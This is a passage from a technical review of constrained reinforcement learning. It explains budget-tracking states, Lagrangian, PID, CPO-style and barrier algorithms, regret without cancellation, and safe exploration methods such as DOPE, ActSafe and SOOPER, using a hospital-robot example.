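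A limit of exactly 0 on the excess is equivalent to an almost-sure constraint, as is a limit of 0 on expected cost. In practice, the limit is set slightly above 0, partly because the Lagrange multiplier could otherwise never decrease.

They illustrate the value of memory with an agent that can either collect one point and continue, or stop. The goal is to collect as many points as possible, up to a limit of 1. If the limit applies to the average total and there is almost no discounting, an optimal policy that ignores its past collects with a probability of about one half each time. About half of its episodes then end with no points, and about a quarter exceed the limit. An agent that tracks its total collects one point and stops.

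They also tested two versions of their method on a simulated car that drives to goals past hazards, with a cost budget of 25. Both versions included the budget in the state, and each policy was trained on a range of budgets.

| Limit on | Average return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Expected excess | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

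The first version met its limit on average but went over budget in more than a third of episodes. The second went over budget about a quarter as often, and its return was only 2 percent lower. When the researchers trained policies for the budget of 25 alone, limiting the excess cut the share of episodes over budget from 32.6 to 0.7 percent, but the return fell from 36.8 to 30.1. The amount of return lost by avoiding over-budget episodes therefore depends heavily on how the agent trains.

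### The same idea for chance and CVaR constraints

A remaining budget also helps when the designer accepts a small probability of exceeding the limit. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, define q(s, b, t) as the probability of running out of budget from state s at step t with b left. For a policy that takes action a there, this satisfies

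q(s, b, t) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b − w, t + 1),

where w is the discounted cost of the action. At the end of the episode, q is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 otherwise. A computer can therefore work backwards from the end, as in ordinary planning. To keep the budget to a manageable number of values, Lu and Yi round costs up and the starting budget down, so that the rounding can only overstate the danger.

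They prove that the amount of data needed to learn a good policy grows roughly in proportion to

1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)

for each pair of state and action. Here ε is the acceptable loss of return, and ρ is a safety margin, in probability, that the policy used for comparison must have. No method can do substantially better in general. The first term also appears in problems with no constraint, and the second is the price of checking safety. Halving the margin quadruples that price. Lu and Yi conclude that chance constraints are hard to compute with but not necessarily hard to learn from data. Their proof assumes that a planner can solve the computational problem, and that each action has only a few possible next states.

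CVaR constraints allow a similar approach. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) adds a state variable that starts at ν, from the CVaR formula, and tracks the running cost. Kushwaha and colleagues describe using the same technique for rules such as "avoid this region unless that event has happened". The designer adds a record of the event to the state, so the agent can tell from its current state whether it may enter.

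## How do algorithms keep expected cost under a limit?

A linear programme can solve a constrained problem if the problem is small and the designer knows every probability. In larger problems, a neural network chooses the actions, and the agent has to improve the network by trial and error. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, estimates the policy's return and cost, and changes the network's weights slightly. It repeats this update hundreds or thousands of times. The main algorithms differ in what an update does when the cost is near or above the limit.

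### Adjusting the penalty during training

The Lagrangian method, which Stooke and colleagues call perhaps the most common algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning, alternates between two steps. The policy step changes the weights to increase J(π) − λC(π), the return minus a penalty of λ per unit of cost. The multiplier step then changes the penalty:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d)),

where d is the limit and α is a step size. The penalty rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. A designer can add this to almost any reinforcement learning algorithm, because it needs only one extra number per constraint.

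The method's weakness is that λ takes time to adjust. In the two-route example, the fast route is worth 6 − λ more than the slow one, and the limit on expected cost is 0.3. Suppose the robot already takes the fast route on 30 percent of trips, which is the best policy, but λ starts at 0. Each update raises the probability of the fast route by 0.02 × (6 − λ), then adds twice the violation to λ. The multiplier doesn't pass 6 until the eighth update, when the robot is taking the fast route on 90 percent of trips. The cost then starts to fall but is still above the limit, so λ keeps rising until it reaches 12. Because the penalty is now twice as high as it should be, the robot soon stops taking the fast route entirely and doesn't take it again for nine updates.

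Engineers call this integral control, because λ is a running sum of past violations. Stooke and colleagues show that the learning process follows the same kind of equation as a weight on a spring. For the simpler case in which the cost must equal the limit, the equation is

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0,

where x stands for the network's weights, g is the cost minus the limit, ∇g is the direction in which the cost rises fastest, and the dots are rates of change. The matrix A acts as friction, and it depends on how the return and the cost curve as the weights change. In the two-route example both are straight lines, so A is zero and nothing damps the swings.

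In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) saw the delay cause problems when they trained a simulated four-legged robot. They rewarded it for running in a wide circle and set a cost for leaving a safe area. The Lagrangian method kept the cost near the limit until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in two simpler tasks but could greatly reduce the return.

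### PID control of the multiplier

A car's cruise control has a similar problem, since it has to hold a speed without overshooting on every hill. Many such devices use PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Stooke and colleagues apply it to the multiplier:

λ = max(0, K_P g + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here I is the running sum of g, and the algorithm never lets this sum fall below zero. ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three weights K_P, K_I and K_D. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

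The proportional term K_P g, which adds friction in the spring equation, responds to a violation immediately and vanishes when the violation ends. The derivative term K_D ∂ raises the penalty while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit. The integral term is still needed because g is zero at the right policy, so only the running sum can hold λ at 6.

The table repeats the two-route example with K_I at 2, first without a proportional term and then with K_P at 20.

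| Update | Fast trips, integral only | λ | Fast trips, with proportional term | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 0.2 | 42% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 73% | 2.3 | 53% | 6.1 |
| 8 | 90% | 6.8 | 49% | 6.9 |
| 16 | 26% | 11.9 | 37% | 6.4 |
| 24 | 0% | 7.5 | 32% | 6.2 |

The proportional term reduces the peak from 90 to 53 percent and removes the swing to zero. But the robot still exceeds its limit of 30 percent at every update in the table, so PID control makes violations smaller without preventing them.

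Stooke and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots that move between goals or buttons and avoid hazards. A larger step size stopped the ordinary method's oscillations, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the return fell. Adding the proportional term kept the cost steady and the return high over a wide range of settings. On one difficult task, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

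Stooke and colleagues also made the method less sensitive to the size of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the right multiplier also becomes 10 times larger, and settings tuned for the old rewards no longer work. They rescaled the effect of the cost on each update to match that of the reward. Learning was then almost identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

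Later evidence for PID control is weaker. *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after a lot of tuning. In the paper's car-driving task, PID control lowered the average cost from 16.7 to 13.7, but the cost that only 1 percent of episodes exceeded rose from 64 to 83.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues' own algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), calculates a new multiplier at every update instead of adjusting an old one. At each update, it searches for the policy with the highest predicted return among those that are similar to the current policy and have a predicted cost within the limit.

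The prediction uses the cost advantage A_C(s, a). This is the extra cost the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, compared with following its current policy from the start. The cost of a new policy π′ differs from that of the current policy π by exactly

C(π′) − C(π) = E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where the average is over the states that π′ visits and the actions it takes there. The agent has not run π′ yet, so it doesn't know which states those are. CPO uses the states that π visited instead.

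This substitution is accurate only if the two policies behave alike. CPO therefore restricts each update to a trust region, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current one is at most δ. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. With δ at 0.01, a hospital robot that takes the fast route on 20 percent of trips can raise that share to about 26 percent in one update. The trust region would allow about 32 percent after the next update, but the cost condition stops the increase at 30. The prediction is exact here because the robot makes its choice in only one state.

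To apply this to a neural network, CPO replaces the return and cost with linear approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one, which makes the problem quick to solve. Because the approximations may be wrong, CPO then shrinks the step until estimates from the data satisfy both conditions.

Errors can still push the policy so far over the cost limit that no policy in the trust region is predicted to meet it. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as the trust region allows.

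### What CPO's bound guarantees

Achiam and colleagues prove that if an update solves the problem exactly, the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

The new policy's actions have an average cost advantage in each state, and ε is the largest of these averages, ignoring sign. With γ at 0.99, δ at 0.01 and ε at 1, the second term is 0.141 × 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,400. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound rules out nothing. Achiam and colleagues used a γ of 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the term to about 5,600, while their cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10.

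The bound is so loose because it divides by 1 − γ twice, once to add up the prediction errors over future steps and once to allow for small differences in behaviour leading the agent into increasingly different states. With γ at 0.99 and ε still at 1, reducing the second term to 1 would require a δ about two million times smaller.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends this analysis and has the same difficulty. It notes that its bound loosens as γ approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks, and that neither its bound nor CPO's accounts for errors in estimating costs and advantages from data.

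Achiam and colleagues also describe a stricter update, which adds to the predicted cost a safety margin that grows with the KL divergence. If the first policy is safe and the estimates are exact, every later policy is safe too. But they expect the steps to be too small to be practical when γ is close to 1, so they chose the trust region instead.

CPO does much better in practice than its bound suggests. It held the cost almost exactly at the limit in the two simplest tasks and roughly enforced the limit in every task. This success came partly from a margin that Achiam and colleagues built into the cost in most of the tasks. They added the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, which made the agent react before it reached the unsafe area and almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors.

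### Projecting back to the limit

CPO needs a recovery step because its two conditions can conflict. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) apply them one after the other in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm, PCPO, first improves the reward within the trust region and ignores the cost. It then moves to the closest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit, a step called projection.

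Suppose the robot takes the fast route on 60 percent of trips, twice its limit. PCPO's reward step raises this to about 67 percent, and the projection then lowers it to the 30 percent limit. CPO's recovery step could lower it only from 60 to about 53 percent, because it must stay in the trust region. PCPO's larger jump works in this example because the prediction is exact, but in a problem with many states, the prediction may be poor that far from the current policy.

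Yang and colleagues' bound for PCPO is the same as CPO's if the current policy is within the limit. Otherwise, δ in the formula becomes δ + hv², where v is the current violation and h is larger when the policy has to change more to reduce the cost. The guarantee therefore weakens as the violation grows. In their own tests on two robot tasks and two traffic tasks, PCPO had about 3.5 times less constraint violation than earlier methods and earned about 15 percent more reward.

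### Solving for the action probabilities

CPO and PCPO both have to invert a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the network. This is too expensive to do exactly, and approximating it adds errors. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, avoid the matrix with an algorithm called FOCOPS. They first ignore the network and work out the best action probabilities within the trust region and the cost limit:

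π*(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp( (A(s, a) − λA_C(s, a)) / τ ).

Here A is the advantage in reward and τ controls how far the probabilities can move. An action becomes more likely if its reward advantage exceeds its cost advantage times λ. In the two-route example, the formula multiplies the odds of the fast route by exp((6 − λ)/τ). If τ is 1.5 and the robot takes the fast route on 20 percent of trips, that share rises to 33 percent when λ is 5 and falls to 11 percent when λ is 7. FOCOPS then uses ordinary gradient descent to train the network to match these probabilities.

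The formula gives the best update only if λ and τ have the right values, and calculating these at every update is impractical in large problems. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep τ fixed and adjust λ with the ordinary Lagrangian rule, which can bring back the delay. They prove the same bound as for CPO, but only for the ideal probabilities, not the network's approximation of them, and only if the current policy is within the limit.

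FOCOPS was tested on six simulated robots with speed limits, with ten training runs for each robot. It had the highest return on five. On the sixth, a Lagrangian method had a slightly higher return but exceeded the limit by almost 9 percent. The average cost of FOCOPS was within the limit on four robots and at most about 3 percent over on the other two.

### Barrier penalties

A barrier penalty starts to act before the cost reaches the limit. *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) adds the term log(d − C(π))/t to the objective for each constraint, where d is the limit and C(π) is the policy's expected cost. The term falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, so the agent gives up some return to stay some distance below it. A larger t lets the agent get closer to the limit.

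In the two-route example, the agent maximises 4 + 6p + log(0.3 − p)/t, where p is the probability of taking the fast route. With t at 20, the best p is about 0.292 and the expected reward is 5.75, which is 1/20 below the optimum of 5.8. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, with m constraints, the expected reward is at most m/t below the optimum.

The proof treats any point where the slope is zero as the best policy. This is valid for a linear programme, but a neural network can have many such points that are far from the best. The method also needs to start from a policy within the limit, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined.

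Liu and colleagues compared IPO with CPO on three tasks. CPO learned faster but stopped improving once it met the constraint, while IPO went on to reach higher returns at lower costs. They also found that raising t increased both reward and cost and slowed learning. Later tests suggest that the barrier is less reliable than these results indicate. When *CSPO* compared twelve methods, IPO finished above the cost limit on eight of nine tasks.

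### Switching between reward and cost

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) uses no penalty. Before each update, the algorithm checks whether every estimated cost is within its limit plus a small tolerance. If so, the update increases the reward and ignores the costs. Otherwise, it picks one violated constraint and reduces that cost, ignoring the reward.

Suppose each update changes the hospital robot's probability of taking the fast route by 5 percentage points, and the tolerance is 2. If the probability starts at 30 percent, a reward step raises it to 35, a cost step returns it to 30, and the two steps keep alternating. The algorithm responds immediately because no multiplier has to rise or fall first, but the robot exceeds its limit after every second update during training.

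When training ends, CRPO picks at random from the policies whose estimated cost was acceptable. This is safer than averaging all the policies from training.

Xu and colleagues prove that after T updates of CRPO, the loss of return and the violation are both at most proportional to 1/√T. They compare this with an earlier analysis of a Lagrangian method, where the bound on the violation shrinks only as 1/T^(1/4) if the agent has to generalise between states. Cutting the violation bound to a tenth takes 100 times as many updates with CRPO and 10,000 times as many with the Lagrangian method. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the Lagrangian method is that slow.

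### Reshaping the trust region

Newer methods change one part of this earlier work at a time. An ordinary trust region can contain unsafe policies, so CPO needs a separate condition on the cost. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic et al., 2025) redesigns the trust region instead. *CSPO* describes this method, C-TRPO, as adding a barrier to the measure of distance between policies, so that the trust region contains only safe ones. Policies close to the cost limit then count as far from the current policy, even if they act almost the same way.

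In *CSPO*'s tests, with a cost limit of 25, C-TRPO finished within the limit on all five running tasks and one of the four navigation tasks. On the other three navigation tasks, its cost was between 28 and 35. A trust region can exclude unsafe policies only if the agent estimates cost accurately, which may be harder when the robot has to navigate around hazards.

### Rewarding a margin of safety

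In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) address instability near the cost limit. They argue that existing penalties start only after a violation, which abruptly changes what the agent learns. This is true of some methods, but they wrongly include IPO, whose barrier takes effect before a violation.

The IP3O algorithm gives the agent a small bonus for staying below the limit. If x is the cost minus the limit, the penalty is ηx when x is positive and ηa(exp(x/a) − 1) when x is negative. The negative values are the bonus, which levels off as the cost falls, so the agent gains little from being extremely cautious. The designer chooses η, the weight of the penalty, and a, which determines how large the bonus can get.

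Hazra and colleagues claim that IP3O has the same solution as the original constrained problem if η is at least as large as the right Lagrange multiplier. The claim fails in the two-route example, where the right multiplier is 6. With η at exactly 6, the best policy does take the fast route on 30 percent of trips. But with η at 10 and a at 0.5, it takes that route on only 4.5 percent, and the expected reward falls from 5.8 to about 4.3. The proof doesn't account for the bonus for reducing the cost just below the limit, which can be worth more than the reward the agent gives up.

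An overcautious agent may still be useful. In experiments by Hazra and colleagues, IP3O had the lowest violations overall on two of three sets of tasks and was close to the best on the third. Some other methods earned more reward on individual tasks but broke the limit. The results depended on the parameter a, which they set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1 for different sets of tasks. In two tasks where they varied it, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.1 increased the reward but led to frequent violations.

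### Approaching the safe set gradually

A projection moves the policy straight to the agent's estimate of where the limit is, but that estimate is unreliable early in training. *SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) instead aims to make the policy a little safer at each update. It first calculates an improved policy without the restrictions of a neural network, which is guaranteed to be closer to the safe set, and then trains a network to copy it. This resembles FOCOPS, but FOCOPS looks for the best update within the limit, while SafeMPO only has to move the policy closer to the safe set.

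If each update halved the violation, a policy's expected cost of 0.7 would fall to 0.5, then 0.4, then 0.35 under a limit of 0.3. Mattick and colleagues prove that methods of this kind converge to the safe set, though policies can still violate the limit along the way. They report that even the simplest version matched or outperformed highly tuned alternatives in difficult tasks, and that the gradual approach made early training more stable.

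### Matching the correction to the slope

*CSPO*, by Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, returns to the delay in the Lagrangian method and also addresses a second problem, that the usual correction doesn't account for how sensitive the cost is to the network's weights. Suppose the cost is 0.2 above the limit. The shortest step back to the limit is 0.1 if the cost falls by 2 for each unit of change in the weights, but 0.4 if it falls by only 0.5. The same correction can therefore overshoot at some weights and barely reduce the cost at others.

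CSPO adds a term to the multiplier while the policy is over the limit, which makes the effective penalty

λ + κg / ‖∇g‖².

‖∇g‖ is the steepness of the cost, and κ, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the violation that the correction aims to remove. The added term works like the proportional term in PID control, except that its strength depends on the steepness. It is zero when the cost is within the limit, and Belouadah and colleagues prove that it leaves the solutions of the constrained problem unchanged. They also prove that a small enough update reduces the violation, but only if the violation is above a certain size. Below that size, the part of the update that increases reward can outweigh the correction.

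The tests covered five running tasks and four navigation tasks, with five training runs each. CSPO's average cost was within the limit on all nine. On all four navigation tasks, it had the best return among the methods that met the limit, though some margins were small. On one, it beat APPO, an earlier method that adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian, by about 3 percent, which is within the uncertainty. PID control earned about a quarter as much as CSPO on two of the navigation tasks. But on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, four other methods stayed within the limit and earned more than CSPO, the best of them by 43 percent.

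Recovery was slower where the cost was steep, as intended. A simulated humanoid took about 6 rounds of training to get back under the limit in steep regions and about 2 in flat ones. The method needs a good estimate of the slope, but Belouadah and colleagues warn that this estimate can be noisy when costs are sparse. That is a serious limitation for safety, because an agent that seldom has accidents has little data on which changes to its policy would cause more of them.

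## Can an agent obey the constraint while it is still learning?

The algorithms described so far measure a policy's cost by running it, so they detect that a policy breaks the limit only after it has done so. To obey the constraint in every episode, an agent has to determine whether a policy meets the limit before running it, which requires information from outside its own trial and error.

### Why the agent needs prior knowledge

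Suppose the hospital robot has to leave a room by one of two identical doors. One leads to the ward and the other to a staircase, where the robot would fall and incur a cost of 1. The threshold on expected cost is 0.3. If the robot picks the left door with probability p, its expected cost is p if the stairs are on the left and 1 − p if they are on the right. At least one of these is 0.5 or more, so every policy breaks the constraint in at least one of the two possible buildings. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that exploring an unknown CMDP without violations requires further assumptions.

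The most direct assumption is that the agent already has a safe policy. Suppose the robot knows that a third door is safe. It can use that door on 70 percent of trips and try one of the others on 30 percent. Its expected cost is then at most 0.3 wherever the stairs are, and it learns which door is which after a single try.

This works because the safe door leaves some slack under the threshold. If the safe door had an expected cost of 0.29, the robot could try an unknown door only about once in 71 trips. Much of the theory therefore assumes that some policy has slack (Slater's condition). This condition alone does not prevent violations, because the agent may not know which policy has slack.

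Another common assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar actions in similar states have similar effects. A robot that has stopped safely from 1 metre per second can then estimate how it would stop from 1.1 metres per second.

Even with this help, the robot may fall down the stairs the first time it tries an unknown door, because most guarantees in this area cover only the expected cost of the policy used in each episode.

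### How errors cancel

Researchers measure learning over K episodes with two running totals. If πₖ is the policy in episode k and π* is the best feasible policy, then

regret = Σ [J(π*) − J(πₖ)]

cumulative violation = Σ [C(πₖ) − d].

A typical theorem shows that both totals grow no faster than √K, ignoring constants and logarithms. The average per episode then shrinks towards zero.

The terms can be negative, so both the total violation and the regret can cancel across episodes. If the violation alternates between +1 and −1, the total after an even number of episodes is zero, though half the episodes were unsafe. Suppose the two-route robot uses the always-fast policy for three trips and the always-slow policy for the next seven. Its violation is 0.7 on each of the first three trips and −0.3 on each of the other seven, for a total of zero. Its total reward is 58, exactly ten times the optimum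 of 5.8, so its regret is also zero, even though it never used the optimal policy.

To rule this out, Müller and colleagues count every negative term as zero. The robot then has a violation of 2.1 and a regret of 12.6 for every ten trips, and both totals grow in proportion to K.

How much this matters depends on the harm. The robot disturbs patients on three trips in ten either way, so cancellation leaves the total accurate but hides how the harm is spread. A robot that went fast for 3,000 trips and then slow for 7,000 would also have a total violation of zero, even though all the harm would fall on the patients who were there for the first 3,000. The average cost over all of training, which Ray and colleagues recommend reporting, doesn't show how the harm is spread either.

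### Damping the oscillations

Lagrangian methods are prone to cancellation because their multiplier swings above and below the right value. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that in 2020 Yonathan Efroni, Shie Mannor and Matteo Pirotta could bound the violation without cancellation for algorithms that solve a linear programme before each episode, but not for their Lagrangian algorithms. They left open whether such a bound was possible.

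Müller and colleagues showed that a Lagrangian method can do it if something damps the swings. Like Lu and colleagues, they give the policy a small bonus for entropy, here with weight τ, and they change the multiplier step to

λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(C(π) − d),

where η is the step size and the result must stay between 0 and a fixed maximum. The factor 1 − ητ shrinks the multiplier a little at every update. With these changes the policies settle down instead of circling the best one. Since the agent doesn't know the true costs and transition probabilities, it uses estimates that are deliberately favourable wherever it has little data.

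The method's regret and violation, both measured without cancellation, provably grow no faster than about K^0.93 over K episodes. The share of episodes that break the limit by more than any chosen amount therefore falls to zero, which no earlier efficient method of this type could guarantee. But this share may fall very slowly. Halving the average violation allowed by a √K bound takes four times as many episodes, while the K^0.93 bound requires nearly 20,000 times as many.

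The tests used a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which reward and safety conflicted. The ordinary method kept breaking the constraint throughout the run. Changing its step size affected the speed of its swings but did not make them smaller. The damped method settled on a safe policy. Müller and colleagues chose its settings by experiment because the settings in their theorem would have taken many episodes to show any benefit.

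### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

None of this prevents violations early in learning. To prevent them, *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the agent starts with a strictly safe policy and knows that policy's expected cost, c₀. The paper's algorithm, OptPess-LP, counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. After n tries, the estimates of reward, cost and transition probabilities have a margin of error proportional to 1/√n. The algorithm adds a multiple of this margin to the estimated cost, so that unfamiliar actions look more dangerous, and a larger multiple to the estimated reward, so that they also look more attractive.

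Before each episode, the algorithm calculates the pessimistic cost of the known safe policy. If this is at least halfway from c₀ to the threshold, the agent runs the safe policy again to collect more data. Otherwise, the algorithm solves a linear programme to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the threshold. With high probability, the true values lie within the margins of error, and in that case every policy the agent runs is safe.

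The two-route example shows why the reward bonus has to be larger than the margin added to the cost. Suppose the robot adds a margin of 0.2 to the fast route's cost of 1. It can then take that route on only 25 percent of trips, because 0.25 × 1.2 reaches the limit of 0.3. For this policy to look as good as the true optimum of 5.8, the fast route needs a bonus of 1.2, which is the margin times the right multiplier of 6. With a smaller bonus, the robot might settle for a cautious policy and never collect the data that would shrink the margin. The right multiplier can be large when there is little slack, so the bonus in OptPess-LP contains the factor 1/(d − c₀).

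Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, implemented OptPess-LP and found it so pessimistic that it kept choosing the safe policy for long stretches. Their own algorithm adds a second kind of optimism. It searches over both policies and transition probabilities, using the probabilities within the margins of error that give the highest expected reward. These could make a policy look safer than it is, so the cost penalty has to be large enough to cover the difference.

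Both algorithms keep regret to about √K with no violations, but DOPE's bound is smaller by a factor of √S, where S is the number of states. DOPE also needs the safe policy for less time. Leaving out constants and logarithms, OptPess-LP may have to run the safe policy for H⁴S³A/(d − c₀)² episodes when the slack is at most 1, and DOPE for H⁴S²A/(d − c₀)², where H is the number of steps per episode and A the number of actions. With ten states, four actions, ten steps and a slack of 1, these formulas give 40 million episodes for OptPess-LP and 4 million for DOPE.

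In one of Bura and colleagues' tests, a wireless base station streamed video to a device. A fast service delivered a packet with 90 percent probability at each step, and a slow one with 10 percent. The agent had to keep the device's buffer from running empty while using the fast service at most five times in ten steps on average. It started with a policy designed for a stricter limit of one use. Over 20 runs, DOPE and OptPess-LP never broke the constraint, while one of Efroni and colleagues' algorithms broke it substantially. DOPE's regret levelled off, while OptPess-LP's was still rising linearly. Both safe algorithms learned more slowly than the unsafe one.

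### Bounded violation and zero violation

Liu and colleagues also consider an agent that knows c₀ but not a policy that achieves it. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is a Lagrangian method that aims for a stricter limit than the real one. The difference shrinks roughly as 1/√k, so the agent is most cautious early on. They prove that the total violation stays within a fixed bound, however long the agent learns.

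This guarantee is weaker than no violation for two reasons. First, the total lets episodes under the limit cancel out episodes over it. The proof depends on this, because extra caution in later episodes offsets errors that would otherwise grow with √K. Second, the bound is enormous. Its main term is the largest possible violation per episode multiplied by roughly H⁴S³A/(d − c₀)² episodes. In the problem with ten states, the agent could break the limit by the largest possible amount in 40 million episodes without exceeding the bound.

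OptPess-LP may spend about the same number of episodes running its safe policy. Both algorithms may need a very long time to learn enough about the problem, and the agent can follow a known safe policy in the meantime.

| Method | What the agent has at the start | Bound on violation | Can errors cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lagrangian | No safe policy | √K | Yes |
| Damped Lagrangian | No safe policy | K^0.93 | No |
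| Linear programme with optimism | No safe policy | √K | No |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | The cost of a safe policy | Constant | Yes |
| OptPess-LP and DOPE | A safe policy and its cost | Zero | No |

### The price of strict feasibility

A designer who cares only about the final policy can ask how much data the agent needs to find it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) answers this for an agent with a simulator that can sample the outcome of any action in any state. The agent explores only in the simulator, so safety during learning isn't an issue.

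If the final policy may fall short of the best return by ε and also exceed the cost limit by ε, the number of samples needed is roughly

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²).

This is the same as for a problem with no constraint. If the policy must meet the limit exactly, the number rises to

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²),

where ζ is the slack, the largest amount by which any policy stays below the limit. They prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

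The two-route example shows where the extra factor comes from. To be sure of meeting the limit despite errors in its estimates, the robot has to aim for a slightly lower one. Each 0.01 reduction in the limit lowers the best reward by 0.06. To lose no more than 0.06, the robot has to know the cost to within about 0.01, whereas an error of 0.06 would be acceptable if small violations were allowed. Estimating the cost six times as accurately takes 36 times as much data.

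In general, the data requirement rises by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)ζ)². When γ is 0.95, this is 400 for a slack of 1 and 40,000 for a slack of 0.1. A designer who can accept a tiny violation or loosen a very tight limit may need far less data. Even under the strict guarantee, the limit applies only to the average of many policies, from which the algorithm returns one at random.

Ruling out violations also takes more data when the agent has no simulator. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* finds that an agent learning from whole episodes of H steps needs about SAH³/ε² samples if small violations are acceptable and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if they are not. Both results apply only to the final policy, so the agent may break the limit while collecting the data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds that the number of samples needed also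 grows as 1/(ε²ζ²) when the goal is a long-run average instead of a discounted sum.

### Learned models and ActSafe

All these methods count visits to each state, which is impossible for a car whose exact position and speed never recur. In a continuous system like this, the agent has to generalise from nearby experience. A common tool is the Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and gives a measure of uncertainty, σ, which is small near past data and large elsewhere. If the true dynamics are smooth enough and the designer knows a bound on their complexity, they lie within a known multiple of σ of the prediction with high probability.

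*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses such a model to judge policies before the agent runs them. The algorithm starts with some policies that the designer knows to be safe. It accepts a new policy if that policy is close enough to one whose expected cost stays within the limit under the worst model that still fits the data. For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores reward and runs whichever accepted policy leads through the situations where the model is most uncertain. This reduces the uncertainty, so more policies become acceptable. After those episodes, the agent maximises reward among the accepted policies.

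The first stage is necessary because an agent that pursued reward from the start might never collect the data needed to show that the best policy is safe. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within its limit in every episode and finds a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. Wendl and colleagues object that the agent can perform arbitrarily badly during the first stage.

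The theorem's guarantee also doesn't carry over to the version that handles large problems. Finding the worst model that fits the data is generally intractable, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that methods of this kind use approximations that lose the original guarantee. For tasks such as control from camera images, As and colleagues combine ActSafe with a neural-network model. They report significantly fewer violations than other methods in standard tests, which is weaker than the theorem's guarantee of no violations.

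### Falling back on a safe policy

SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, keeps a cautious policy in reserve. At every step, it adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic prediction of the cost still to come if the agent takes its proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. The agent takes the proposed action if the sum is below the limit; otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

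Suppose a car's total cost for an episode is limited to 10, without discounting, and it has already incurred a cost of 6. The car can take its proposed action if the predicted cost for the rest of the episode is 3, but not if uncertainty about the action raises the prediction to 5.

The agent improves by practising in its learned model. A practice run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the return that policy would earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can earn more on its own. A bonus for visiting uncertain situations makes it explore, so it does not need a separate exploration stage that ignores reward. Since the practice problem has no constraint, the designer can use a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

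Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also bound the total regret over N episodes by √N times a factor that reflects how hard the dynamics are to learn. The proof assumes that the cautious policy's expected cost is no higher than the best policy's from every state, including states that the cautious policy would never have entered. This is a strong assumption for a policy trained on old data or in an imperfect simulator.

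The check is also stricter than the constraint, because a low-cost episode cannot make up for a high-cost one. In the two-route example, it would rule out the fast route, as an almost-sure limit does, however well the robot knew the costs. This does not contradict the regret theorem, which covers smooth problems with continuous actions, but designers with problems like the robot's should expect some loss.

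The implemented version replaces the Gaussian process with several neural networks and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. The truth is not guaranteed to lie within the range of their predictions, though Wendl and colleagues found the estimates reliable in practice. They tested the method, SOOPER, on five simulated tasks in which the cautious policy came from a simulator with the wrong physics. They did five training runs per task and estimated average costs from 128 episodes at a time. By these estimates, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks. Its final return matched or beat that of every other method that also stayed within the limit.

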